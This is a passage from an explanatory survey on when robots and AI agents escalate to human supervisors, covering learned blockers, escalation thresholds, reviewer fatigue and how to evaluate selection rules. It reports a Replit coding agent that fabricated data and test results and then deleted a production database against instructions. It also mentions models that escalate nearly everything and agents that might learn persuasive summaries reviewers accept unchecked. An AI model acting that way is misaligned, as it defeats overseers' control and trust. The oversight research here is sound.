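ThriftyDAgger did best, and removing either score reduced its successes by 24. It also collected more than twice as many human actions as HG-DAgger, so some of its advantage may come from having more data. But the amount of data doesn't explain all of it, because the robot that learned only from demonstrations received extra ones to make up for the missing interventions and still succeeded just 24 times.

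Whether ThriftyDAgger saves effort depends on how long a person needs to switch tasks. Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as the number of handovers multiplied by the sum of the switching time and the actions per handover. By that formula, ThriftyDAgger burdens the supervisor less than SafeDAgger only if a switch takes longer than about eight of the robot's steps. Anyone who has to put down other work and study a screen will probably take longer than that.

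A study with ten people supports this. Each person supervised three simulated robots and played a card-matching game between requests. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and the person found 33 pairs of cards. With LazyDAgger, the next best method, the robots completed 5.1 tasks and the person found 20.9 pairs. The robots also completed 5.1 tasks when participants had no card game and had to watch all three robots and choose when to step in.

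None of this would save the vase, which is too familiar to count as novel. The risk score would also be low, because it measures only failure at the task, and the delivery robot delivers its parcel whether or not the vase breaks.

Later work gives more of the decision to software. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains an intervention agent that decides when to take over from a robot's policy, what to do instead and when to hand control back. A person can still take over as a last resort.

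### Training a replacement for the person who blocks

Saunders and colleagues have a human overseer check every action the agent proposes, regardless of how confident the agent is. After four hours on Atari games, a program trained on the overseer's decisions took over the checking. When the catastrophes were of a simple kind, the scheme prevented all of them without affecting the agent's learning. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, trained for comparison, failed through catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases what a network learned earlier. An agent's recent good behavior is therefore not enough reason to remove the checks.

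Saunders and colleagues estimate that their scheme would need an infeasible amount of human labor in harder environments. For example, if the delivery robot tries something catastrophic once in 10,000 steps, a person has to watch a million steps to collect 100 examples for the replacement, which takes about 278 hours at one step a second. The examples also become rarer as the robot improves, and the remaining ones may differ in kind from those the replacement has seen.

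Testing the replacement also requires examples of catastrophes. If it blocks all 20 that the supervisor set aside for the test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, the supervisor needs about 300 catastrophes and no misses. Overall accuracy is a poor measure, because a program that never blocks anything is right on 99.99% of steps.

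### What theory can guarantee

A low average error rate is not enough for an agent that cannot recover from a catastrophe. If it avoids catastrophe with probability 0.9999 at each step, it has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step to get an overall chance for the run. They define regret as the overall chance for the mentor, whom the agent can ask for help, minus the agent's own. They look for a method whose regret and share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero as runs get longer.

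They rely on the following assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy and shows the agent its action when asked.
- Knowledge carries over between similar situations, which they call *local generalization*. If the agent uses the mentor's action from a past situation x′ in the present situation x, its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most L × the distance between x and x′, for some constant L.
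- The mentor's policy belongs to a family that the agent knows, and the family is simple enough for an agent to learn when no mistake is fatal.

The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy, lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers, and usually picks a policy at random according to the weights. At every step it has a small fixed chance of asking a question, which keeps the number of mistakes down. It also asks whenever the current state is too far from every past case in which the mentor took the proposed action, which keeps each remaining mistake from being very dangerous. The random questions resemble the supervisor's reserve of randomly drawn routine states. The distance check responds only to unfamiliarity, so the agent would ask about a strange corridor as readily as about a strange staircase.

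If n numbers describe each situation, the regret over T steps shrinks at least as fast as about T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows no faster than about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The second exponent is below 1, so the share of steps on which the agent asks falls toward zero as the run gets longer. With n = 1 and a million steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 100,000 questions, or 10% of steps. With n = 10, it is 72% of steps, and the run would have to last 10⁸⁴ steps for the bound to fall to 1%. These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might need far fewer questions.

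Plaut and colleagues prove that no method works in general without the limit on how complicated the mentor's policy can be. Either the agent keeps asking at a constant rate, or in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides a line of possible situations into many sections, each with its own right action, so an answer about one section gives no information about the next. With 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions, a million steps and L = 1, the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. A wrong guess there causes a catastrophe with a probability of only 1 in 40,000 on average, but the agent guesses so many times that its chance of finishing the run safely is roughly 1 in 80,000.

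Local generalization matters just as much. If any departure from the mentor could be fatal, the agent must make no mistakes, and Plaut and colleagues show that this is impossible even when the other conditions hold. The assumption could easily fail for the delivery robot. If its sensors record position and speed but not objects, a bare stand and a stand with a vase look identical, so the distance between them is zero even though the mentor would act differently. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so it is worthless if the mentor is careless.

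A robot that never leaves its charging dock avoids catastrophe but isn't useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to reward. Its agent earns nearly as much reward as the mentor would from the same starting point, even where some actions can't be undone, and it asks for help less and less often. Many earlier guarantees compare the agent with a good policy only on the states the agent reached. A robot that has fallen down the stairs can meet that standard, because no policy could do better from the bottom.

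### Asking early enough

A request for help has to come while the answer can still change what happens. Suppose the delivery robot moves at one meter per second and the reviewer takes 20 seconds to reply. Twenty meters from the stand, the robot has time to correct any mistake, so the action gap is close to zero. The gap peaks half a meter away and falls back to zero once the vase is toppling. If the robot asks when the gap peaks and keeps moving, the answer arrives about 19 seconds after the robot hits the vase. A request's *lead time* is the time between the request and the last moment when an answer is useful.

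A robot that can stop safely may ask at the stand and wait. One that can't stop has to ask 20 meters away, before it knows whether the question is necessary. Say that the robot turns off before reaching the stand on 70% of trips, and that it has a 5% chance of hitting the vase on the rest. With costs of 1 and 50, it has these options:

- Asking 20 meters away costs 1 on every trip.
- Carrying on without asking costs 0.3 × 0.05 × 50 = 0.75.
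- Stopping at the stand to ask costs 0.3 × (1 + the cost of waiting).

Stopping is the best option if the penalty for waiting is less than 1.5. If the robot can't stop, it should carry on, although asking at the stand would clearly be worthwhile if the reply were instant. If the penalty for hitting the vase were 500, carrying on would have an expected penalty of 7.5 and the robot should ask early, even though most of those questions would turn out to be unnecessary.

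The score that triggers a request therefore has to account for everything the agent might do before a reply arrives. ThriftyDAgger's risk score looks ahead by estimating whether the robot will finish the task, while SafeDAgger compares only the present action with the expert's. For a known hazard, a supervisor with a simulator can find the last recoverable state by attempting rescues, as described earlier, and then set the request to come before that state by the longest time a reviewer usually takes.

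Asking for help after an accident can still be useful if a person can undo the damage. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) study robots that get stuck during training, for example when an arm pushes an object off a table and someone has to pick it up. Their algorithm learns to avoid such states and to call a person if the robot enters one anyway, so nobody has to watch the whole session.

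An agent's earlier mistakes can give some warning of later ones. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, tested whether an agent's past errors help to predict its next one. In a dataset of 9,017 agent decisions, including 270 failures, adding the history of failures improved the predictions by 4.2 units of log-likelihood per 1,000 decisions (90% interval 1.9 to 7.0). This gain is small, raising the average likelihood of each outcome by about 0.4%. Predictions also improved on a smaller set of coding sessions, but Yan and colleagues chose those sessions selectively and describe their labels as provisional.

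They also recount how, in July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent had earlier fabricated data and test results. A supervisor who had taken control at the first fabrication would have done so well before the deletion. Yan and colleagues note that if supervisors detect errors late, more errors can build up before anyone takes over.

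### Language-model agents that decide for themselves

A coding agent can usually wait for an answer without anything going wrong, so asking just before it runs a dangerous command is early enough, but it has to recognize when it is about to run one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions where records showed what people did: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer.

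Each model first made a prediction, then chose in a second turn whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers usually told the model how accurate a simple rule was for cases of that kind, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They varied this accuracy to estimate the level at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its *implicit threshold*. The last column of the table converts each threshold into the cost ratio that would make it correct.

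| Model | Implicit threshold | Correct if an error costs this many times as much as a question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% comes from extending a fitted line, and means the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. If an error is 50 times as bad as a question, the first six models would act too often. The last two would not, but only because they would ask about almost everything. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold, so these figures are little help in predicting how a newer model would behave.

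The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. In runs without the hint, the researchers inferred each model's estimate from how often it escalated. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on toxic comments.

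DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, so a model should act only when its answer is at least 75% likely to be right. They counted how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
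| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B needed both changes to improve much. More reasoning alone improved its predictions but also made the model escalate less, and the two effects canceled out.

Fine-tuning worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error and compare the result with the cost of asking. The model chose correctly almost every time, including on the film task, which was not in its training data. But the training taught it only to apply the threshold, not to estimate its own accuracy, p, which is the hardest part of the problem and which the prompt had supplied. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score dropped to about 84%. At a cost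 ratio of 4, where the exact accuracy matters most, it scored only 48% to 68%.

All these tasks were single yes-or-no decisions with known costs. In a long run, an agent also has to notice which of its many steps are worth asking about, and the study doesn't test that.

### Fixed rules for irreversible actions

Agents can also learn when to ask by trial and error. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an agent with a fixed policy chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust it or check. Both are penalized for safety violations and for interacting. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the agent learned to ask near the lava and the human learned to check there. They ended with no violations, although the simulated human knew nothing about the goal and chose a random action that avoided the lava. Overman and Bayati also trained two language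 models with 30 billion parameters to play these roles in simulated tool-use tasks, such as granting guests access to a smart lock, and report fewer safety violations.

This kind of learning requires violations to occur, which is acceptable in a simulator. It also depends on the agent's cooperation. Overman and Bayati want to study what makes an agent defer voluntarily, so in their game the human can replace an action only if the agent has asked.

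The alternative is a fixed rule, such as requiring a person's approval before any command that deletes a database. If an error is 100,000 times as bad as asking a question, the agent should act alone only when it is more than 99.999% likely to be right. To check a confidence estimate that high, a supervisor would need about 300,000 trials without an error. Hardly anyone can run that many, so it makes sense to ignore the agent's confidence and always ask in such cases.

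A fixed rule can waste questions if it is too broad. A coding agent may delete hundreds of temporary files a day, and a reviewer who has to approve each deletion will soon stop reading the requests. Exempting the agent's own working folder would remove most of these requests. The rule can also be too narrow, because it covers only the dangers somebody thought of, and so would miss the vase.

The two approaches fail in different situations, so a supervisor can use fixed rules for the few actions known to be irreversible and very harmful, and learned escalation for the rest. The fixed rules have to be enforced outside the agent. Replit's agent was instructed not to make changes, but it deleted the database anyway. If the database had blocked the command until a person approved it, the agent couldn't have deleted the data without approval.

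## Allowing for the reviewer's attention and mistakes

Requiring approval protects a database only if the person approving notices that the command is wrong. Most of the methods described so far assume that the reviewer answers at once and is always right. If an error costs 50 times as much as a question, the robot should ask a perfect reviewer whenever its chance of being right is below 0.98, as before. If the reviewer overlooks a wrong action with probability m and approves it, that threshold falls to

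1 − 1/(50 × (1 − m)).

An inattentive reviewer makes each question less useful, so the robot should ask fewer of them. The threshold for asking is 0.98 with a perfect reviewer, 0.97 with one who overlooks 30% of wrong actions, and 0.90 with one who overlooks 80%. Asking less doesn't help when a command must never go wrong, such as a deletion, and a reviewer who overlooks 30% of wrong deletions removes only 70% of the risk. The share of wrong actions overlooked, m, depends partly on which states the reviewer sees, so the supervisor has some influence over it.

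### Rare errors are easy to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs and varied how many of the images contained a tool. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, compared how well mammogram readers found the same cancers in ordinary clinical work and in a test where cancers were common. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analyzed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* gives the figures for the mammograms, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely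 to Be Missed* gives those for the game.

| Task | How often the target appeared | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool among photographs (Wolfe and colleagues) | 50% of images | 7% |
| | 10% | 16% |
| | 1% | 30% |
| Cancer in mammograms (Evans and colleagues) | often, in a test | 12% |
| | rarely, in the clinic | 30% |
| Illegal items in a game (Mitroff and Biggs) | more than 1% of the time | 8% |
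| | less than 0.15% | 73% |

The mammogram comparison is the most relevant to a professional reviewer, because the cancers were the same in both settings. In the game, the rare items were different objects from the common ones, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

People still miss rare targets when there are plenty of others to find. When Wolfe and colleagues mixed targets of different frequencies in one task, people missed 11% of the common ones, 25% of the less common ones and 52% of the very rare ones. So a reviewer who often finds errors in doorways may still miss the rare error beside the vase.

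*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. It separated *sensitivity*, how well people can tell targets from everything else, from the *criterion*, how much evidence people want before they report a target. Rarity made the criterion much stricter, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but had no reliable effect on sensitivity.

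To see what a stricter criterion does, suppose the evidence of an error in each state is a normally distributed number with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 when the robot's action is right and 2.5 when it is wrong. A reviewer who reports an error whenever the number exceeds 1.25 misses 11% of errors and rejects 11% of correct actions. If the cut-off rises to 2, the reviewer misses 31% of errors but rejects only 2% of correct actions. In a queue of 200 states with two errors, the stricter cut-off leads to about 5 mistakes instead of 21, so it is a sensible adjustment if all mistakes are equally bad. But if missing an error is 100 times as bad as rejecting a correct action, the stricter cut-off is worse, because its mistakes are on average as bad as 66 wrongly rejected actions, compared with 42 for the looser one.

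The true shift may be smaller than 1.8 standard deviations, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers outside the laboratory seldom get such feedback, so their shift may be smaller.

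Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. When people sort ambiguous items into categories, they may start to count milder cases as members of a category that has become rare. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) reports that feedback determines which effect appears. Deciding whether a shell command is risky seems closer to that kind of sorting than to spotting a tool in a picture. A reviewer of a well-behaved coding agent might therefore begin to reject harmless commands instead of approving harmful ones. But in the applied search tasks that Caruso and colleagues describe, removing feedback eliminated the strict bias without reliably reversing it.

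Wandering attention and haste also contribute to misses of rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) describes many misses as hasty responses that people fix if they can correct their last answer. In later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, being able to correct an answer did not eliminate the effect. An undo button is still easy to provide, though it helps only if the agent waits a moment before acting.

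### How the mix of states affects the answers

The robot in the earlier example errs in 0.695% of the states in its log. A representative queue of 200 states would contain one or two errors, making them about as rare as the targets that Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers missed 30% of the time. With 100 flagged and 100 routine states, errors make up 10% of the queue, and with 170 flagged states they make up 17%. If the same miss rates applied, the reviewer would find about one error in the representative queue and 17 of the 20 or so in the queue with 100 flagged states. Those exact numbers are not reliable for a different task, but filling more of the queue with flagged states probably improves detection as well as supplying more errors to detect.

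A queue enriched with likely errors may also produce more false alarms, because a reviewer who expects errors needs less evidence to report one. In a live run, a false alarm causes a delay or a needless takeover, and people tend to take over needlessly even after watching a policy act correctly. When the reviewer is teaching the robot, a false alarm marks a correct action as wrong.

False alarms do the most damage when the supervisor is measuring the overall error rate. In the even split, each routine answer stands for 990 states, so one false alarm among them adds 0.99 percentage points to the estimate, which is more than the true rate. Missing one error in a flagged state lowers the estimate by only 0.01 points. The importance weights can't fix this because they correct for how the supervisor chose the states, not for wrong answers.

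In a representative sample, the supervisor could correct the reported rate with a standard formula:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (h − f),

where h is the share of real errors the reviewer catches and f is the share of correct actions the reviewer rejects. If h is 84% and f is 1%, a reported rate of 1.58% becomes 0.70%. But if the supervisor believes that f is 0.5%, the same report becomes 1.29%. Measuring f that precisely takes many cases with known answers. It is usually easier to have someone else check every routine state that the reviewer marks as an error, since there will be few of them. This removes false alarms but leaves the misses.

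### Inserting known cases

Many attempts to reduce the prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before answering, showing them half the display at a time, and using an eye tracker to point out areas they haven't looked at. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier group tried seven changes and only one improved detection. It interrupted the work with bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms.

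Becker and colleagues instead scattered the extra trials through the task. Their participants, university students, searched for a letter T, and in most experiments also an O, among similar shapes. The researchers knew that each extra trial contained a target, and usually told participants afterwards where it was. In the last experiment, with 50 extra trials among 150 real ones, the detection rate on the real trials rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, while false alarms stayed below 2%.

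The benefit depended on which target the researchers inserted. In that experiment, detection of the target used in 80% of the inserted trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while the three-point rise for the other target was not statistically significant. In an earlier experiment, detection did not improve for a target that never appeared in the inserted trials. This may be because people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had met most often, as eye tracking showed. Inserting pictures of a robot on the stairs would therefore probably not help a reviewer notice a vase. However, the two targets, T and O, were chosen to look different. Inserting varied examples of one broad kind of danger might work better, but Becker and colleagues leave that to future research.

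Inserting known cases also takes up the reviewer's time. If a reviewer has time for 200 states and 50 of them are known cases, only 150 are real. At the detection rates from the last experiment, the reviewer would find 19% fewer real errors than if all 200 were real. Even if fewer known cases gave the whole benefit, the reviewer would find fewer real errors overall once known cases filled more than 8% of the queue. Known cases make more sense when the reviewer has to see every request anyway, or when the supervisor needs to know how many errors the reviewer misses.

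Measuring a reviewer's detection rate requires a fairly large number of planted errors. A reviewer who catches 15 of 20 has an observed detection rate of 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 91%. The supervisor must leave planted errors out when estimating how often the robot errs. In a live system, the software must also block a planted dangerous command even if the reviewer approves it.

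Airports already use the technique in a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners immediately when they catch one. Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection improved in airports that adopted the system compared with those that didn't, and screeners found the work more engaging. But the performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily tell which settings matter.

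Results from other tasks are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes* (Paavola and Moore, 2025) studied people watching moving scenes, which is closer to overseeing a robot. Adding a probe task narrowed the difference in miss rates between rare and common targets, but only because people missed more of the common ones.

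### A reviewer who gets tired

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate. A program scores each action that a coding agent proposes and escalates those above a threshold. After ℓ requests, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points with each further request until reliability reaches 20% at the 65th.

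Suppose an agent proposes 125 actions, ten of which are dangerous and spread evenly through the requests. The numbers below use Turan's formula with a capacity of 25.

| Requests sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions among them | Missed by the program | Missed by the reviewer | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 45 | 9 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 125 | 10 | 0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

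Sending the reviewer more requests helps at first because the program lets fewer dangerous actions through. Beyond some point, the extra requests are mostly about harmless actions, and they tire the reviewer before the remaining dangerous ones arrive.

Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labeled actions, with scores from fixed rules and a language model, and found the same pattern.

| Capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger missed at that share | Danger missed when escalating everything |
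|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This result comes from a model, and Turan has not tested it on people. The decline in safety follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and the formula's slope and minimum are also assumed. The formula has no term for rest and assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake. The best shares are high because Turan chose hard cases and labeled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking. For an agent whose actions are nearly all harmless, the best share would probably be much lower.

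The order of the requests also matters. If the reviewer could handle the riskiest actions first, extra low-risk requests would come last and couldn't tire the reviewer before the important decisions, so in this model escalating more would never reduce safety. A supervisor reviewing yesterday's log can sort it by risk, but a reviewer approving actions during a run has to take them roughly as they come.

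### People supervising agents

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, observed people supervising an agent as it used websites with 16 types of deceptive design, such as pre-ticked boxes for sharing personal data. The supervisor could watch the agent, override it and let it resume. Supervision helped the agent avoid more of the traps, but people still fell for some of them. Their attention narrowed, and supervising added to their mental load. People working without the agent also fell for traps, through mental shortcuts and habitual compliance. A supervisor with the same habits may approve a pre-ticked box that the agent overlooked.

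Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents gradually weakens the skills it requires. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users click through so many prompts that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Their position paper draws on other people's research and on developers' accounts of their own work, and does not measure how quickly approvals become careless. They also suggest that if developers use careless approvals in training as evidence of good actions, an agent could learn to write confident summaries that people accept without checking. This risk is plausible, but they present it only as a possibility.

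Their proposed remedies include giving reviewers breaks, rotating them between tasks, planting errors, and watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data.

### Choosing the queue, the context and the number of reviewers

Requests must be few enough for the reviewer to stay attentive and answer quickly. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds per request on average can answer 120 an hour. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive at random and answer times vary, the average time from request to answer is 1/(120 − requests per hour) hours. That is one minute at 60 requests an hour, three minutes at 100 and six minutes at 110. A robot that can't safely stop and wait needs a reviewer with plenty of spare time, even if that person looks idle.

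Turan knows of no measured fatigue curve for people reviewing agents' actions, so a supervisor has to find the right session length by trial. One way is to insert known errors near the beginning and end of sessions and compare how many the reviewer catches. Detecting a drop in the catch rate from 90% to 70% with reasonable confidence takes about 60 known errors at each end, collected over many sessions. Until the supervisor has those results, frequent breaks are an easy precaution.

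The simplest way to raise the share of dangerous cases in live review is to stop sending harmless ones. Suppose the robot sends 100 requests a day and one of them is an error. If a narrower rule sends only 20 and keeps the error nine times out of ten, errors make up 4.5% of the queue instead of 1%, and the reviewer has a fifth of the work. The supervisor can check a separate random sample of the excluded requests. Inserted cases are worth using for very rare kinds of danger, provided the supervisor varies them and doesn't expect them to help with dangers nobody has thought of.

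The reviewer also needs enough context to see the error. If the camera image cuts off the stand, even an attentive reviewer can't notice the vase. For a coding agent, the display could show the exact command, the files it would change, whether the change is reversible, and the few steps that led to it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend having people record their own judgment before they see the agent's recommendation, because seeing it first can influence them.

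They also recommend reviewing related actions as a batch. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, 18% of 20-step batches contain an error, so the reviewer finds one more often than when checking single steps. But a batch takes longer to search, which gives the reviewer more chances to miss the error. Batch review also can't prevent harm if the agent has already carried out the steps.

If missing one error could do serious harm, a second reviewer may be worthwhile. If two people each independently miss 30% of errors, both miss only 9%. But they may miss the same errors. For example, if 20% of errors are invisible in the display and each person independently misses an eighth of the rest, each still misses 30%, but both miss about 21%. Improving the display would then help more than adding a person. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second searcher reduced the prevalence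 effect and another in which it didn't.

The second reviewer should see the same queue as the first, without the first reviewer's answers. If errors made up 10% of the queue and the first reviewer removed 84% of them, errors would make up less than 2% of what remained, and a second reviewer who saw only the remainder would again be looking for something rare. If either reviewer can block an action, false alarms also nearly double, so it makes sense to reserve the second review for irreversible actions. The two should agree beforehand on what counts as dangerous. When Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in the role of different reviewers, the cautious one called 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87. These reviewers were simulated, but real reviewers with different tolerances for risk could disagree in the same way, and a supervisor who counted every disagreement as a missed error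 would misjudge them both.

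## Testing whether the selection worked

Suppose the delivery robot's supervisor asks 200 questions about flagged states and retrains the robot, which then breaks fewer vases. The robot might have improved just as much after 200 random questions, or after extra training with no questions at all. To find out, the supervisor has to train the same robot several times, changing only the rule for choosing states.

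### What to hold equal

A fair comparison of selection rules should require the same effort from the reviewer under each rule. *Active Learning within Constrained Environments through Imitation of an Expert Questioner* (Bullard, Schroecker and Chernova, 2019) compared programs that learned to recognize things like fruit and snacks by asking questions. The paper's own program took account of how much time and how many questions it had left. With plenty of both, it learned far more than the other programs, but in the session the paper examined, it had asked 134 questions, while two of the others had asked 22 and 9. Bullard and colleagues say this difference largely explains its lead. When questions were scarce and time was not, it only tied with the better of those two programs.

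A fair test compares sets of selected and random states that take the reviewer the same total time to label, even if one set contains more states. In *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, a review of 164 studies on monitoring wildlife with recordings and photographs, McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026) point out that uncertainty scores tend to pick ambiguous items, which take experts longest to label. If the robot's reviewer takes 40 seconds to label an uncertain state and 15 to label a random one, then 100 uncertain states should be compared with about 267 random ones.

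Random selection from the same pool is the minimum baseline. Kath, Gouvêa and Sonntag (2026), in *The Speed-up Factor*, found that 241 of 306 papers testing active-learning methods included it, so about a fifth did not. One random run isn't enough, because its result also depends on chance. McEwen and colleagues cite a survey in which the reported performance of random sampling varied by as much as 13% between studies with the same data and settings.

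A rule meant to account for danger should also beat density-weighted disagreement, the rule Judah and colleagues used for the bicycle task. If it beats only random selection, its advantage may come from selecting uncertain states, and the danger score may add nothing. Another useful baseline is to choose randomly among the flagged states, which shows whether ranking them matters.

The size of the lead depends on when the test stops. Kath and colleagues describe a learning curve of the form

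performance after x answers = a(1 − e^(−x/b)),

where a is the ceiling and a larger b means slower learning. Suppose the ceiling is 90% and b is 600 for random selection but 150 for a new rule. The new rule leads by 37 percentage points after 150 answers, by 31 after 600, and by less than 2 after 2,400, although it needs a quarter as many answers throughout. That ratio, 150/600 = 0.25, is the *speed-up factor*, and despite the name, lower is better. It assumes that both rules reach the same ceiling. A rule that never asks about ordinary states may not, so the supervisor should look at the full curves as well.

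*Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (2023) tests every method with three amounts of initial data, because a learner that starts with too little may choose its questions badly.

Training also has to be repeated with different random seeds. *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains why five repetitions are too few for a common test, the exact paired permutation test. The test compares the observed differences with those produced by every way of swapping the two methods' results within pairs. Five pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the 5% level even if the new rule wins all five times. With six pairs, the minimum is 0.031.

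Claims about how selection affects human feedback need to be tested with real people. Erskine and colleagues simulated four trainers who gave the right feedback with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 in every state. Real reviewers probably make more mistakes in ambiguous states, which are the ones an uncertainty rule selects, so the rule's advantage could shrink or disappear.

### Choosing a measure

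The right measure depends on what the answers are for.

| Purpose | What to measure | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching the robot to avoid harm | Harm per 1,000 fresh runs after training | A robot that never leaves its dock scores zero, so report its return too |
| Teaching it to do its job | Average return on fresh runs | A rare disaster barely changes the average |
| Measuring its error rate | Distance from the true rate, and how often the 95% intervals contain it | This requires a log with known answers |
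| Stopping harm during a run | Harm that gets past the reviewer, with the reviewer's time and false alarms | A simulated reviewer never gets tired |
| Finding new hazards | Distinct dangerous states found per hour of review | Near-copies of one state inflate the count |
| Deciding when to escalate | Calibration: how often the robot is right when it reports 98% confidence | Errors in opposite directions can cancel out |

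Most active-learning papers report only general performance. In Kath and colleagues' review, just 7 of the 306 papers reported how many of the target cases a method found.

Some robotics papers combine benefit and effort in one number. *IIFL* (2023) defines the *return on human effort* as a robot fleet's average performance divided by the human effort it required. This rewards efficiency, but it can favor a rule that rarely calls for human help. A fleet that completes 50 deliveries with one hour of help scores 50, while one that completes 90 with three hours scores 30. If performance means completed deliveries, the score also ignores broken vases.

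*Fleet-DAgger* (2022) therefore reports not only the ratio but also the number of completed tasks, the number of "hard resets", in which a person physically rescues a robot, and the time robots spend waiting for rescue. It suggests that in one difficult task, rescuing stuck robots first only gave them more opportunities to get stuck again. A robot waiting for rescue can't get stuck again, so the number of hard resets is meaningful only relative to the time the robots were running.

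### A rule that asks when learning stalls

*Selective progress-aware querying*, or SPARQ, shows why the random baseline matters. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) describes this method, designed for a robot that learns by trial and error with occasional human help. The robot asks for help when its performance has dropped by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps, provided it has questions left and has waited long enough since the last one. The helper's action then replaces the robot's own.

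The test of the rule used a simulated arm that had to pick up a cube from a table. A program acted as the helper, and the results were taken after 50,000 training steps.

| Rule | Success rate | Questions per success | Return after subtracting the cost of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 61% | 0 | 91.1 |
| Ask at random | 100% | 0.63 | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 0.66 | 192.4 |
| Always ask | 100% | 1.33 | 198.4 |

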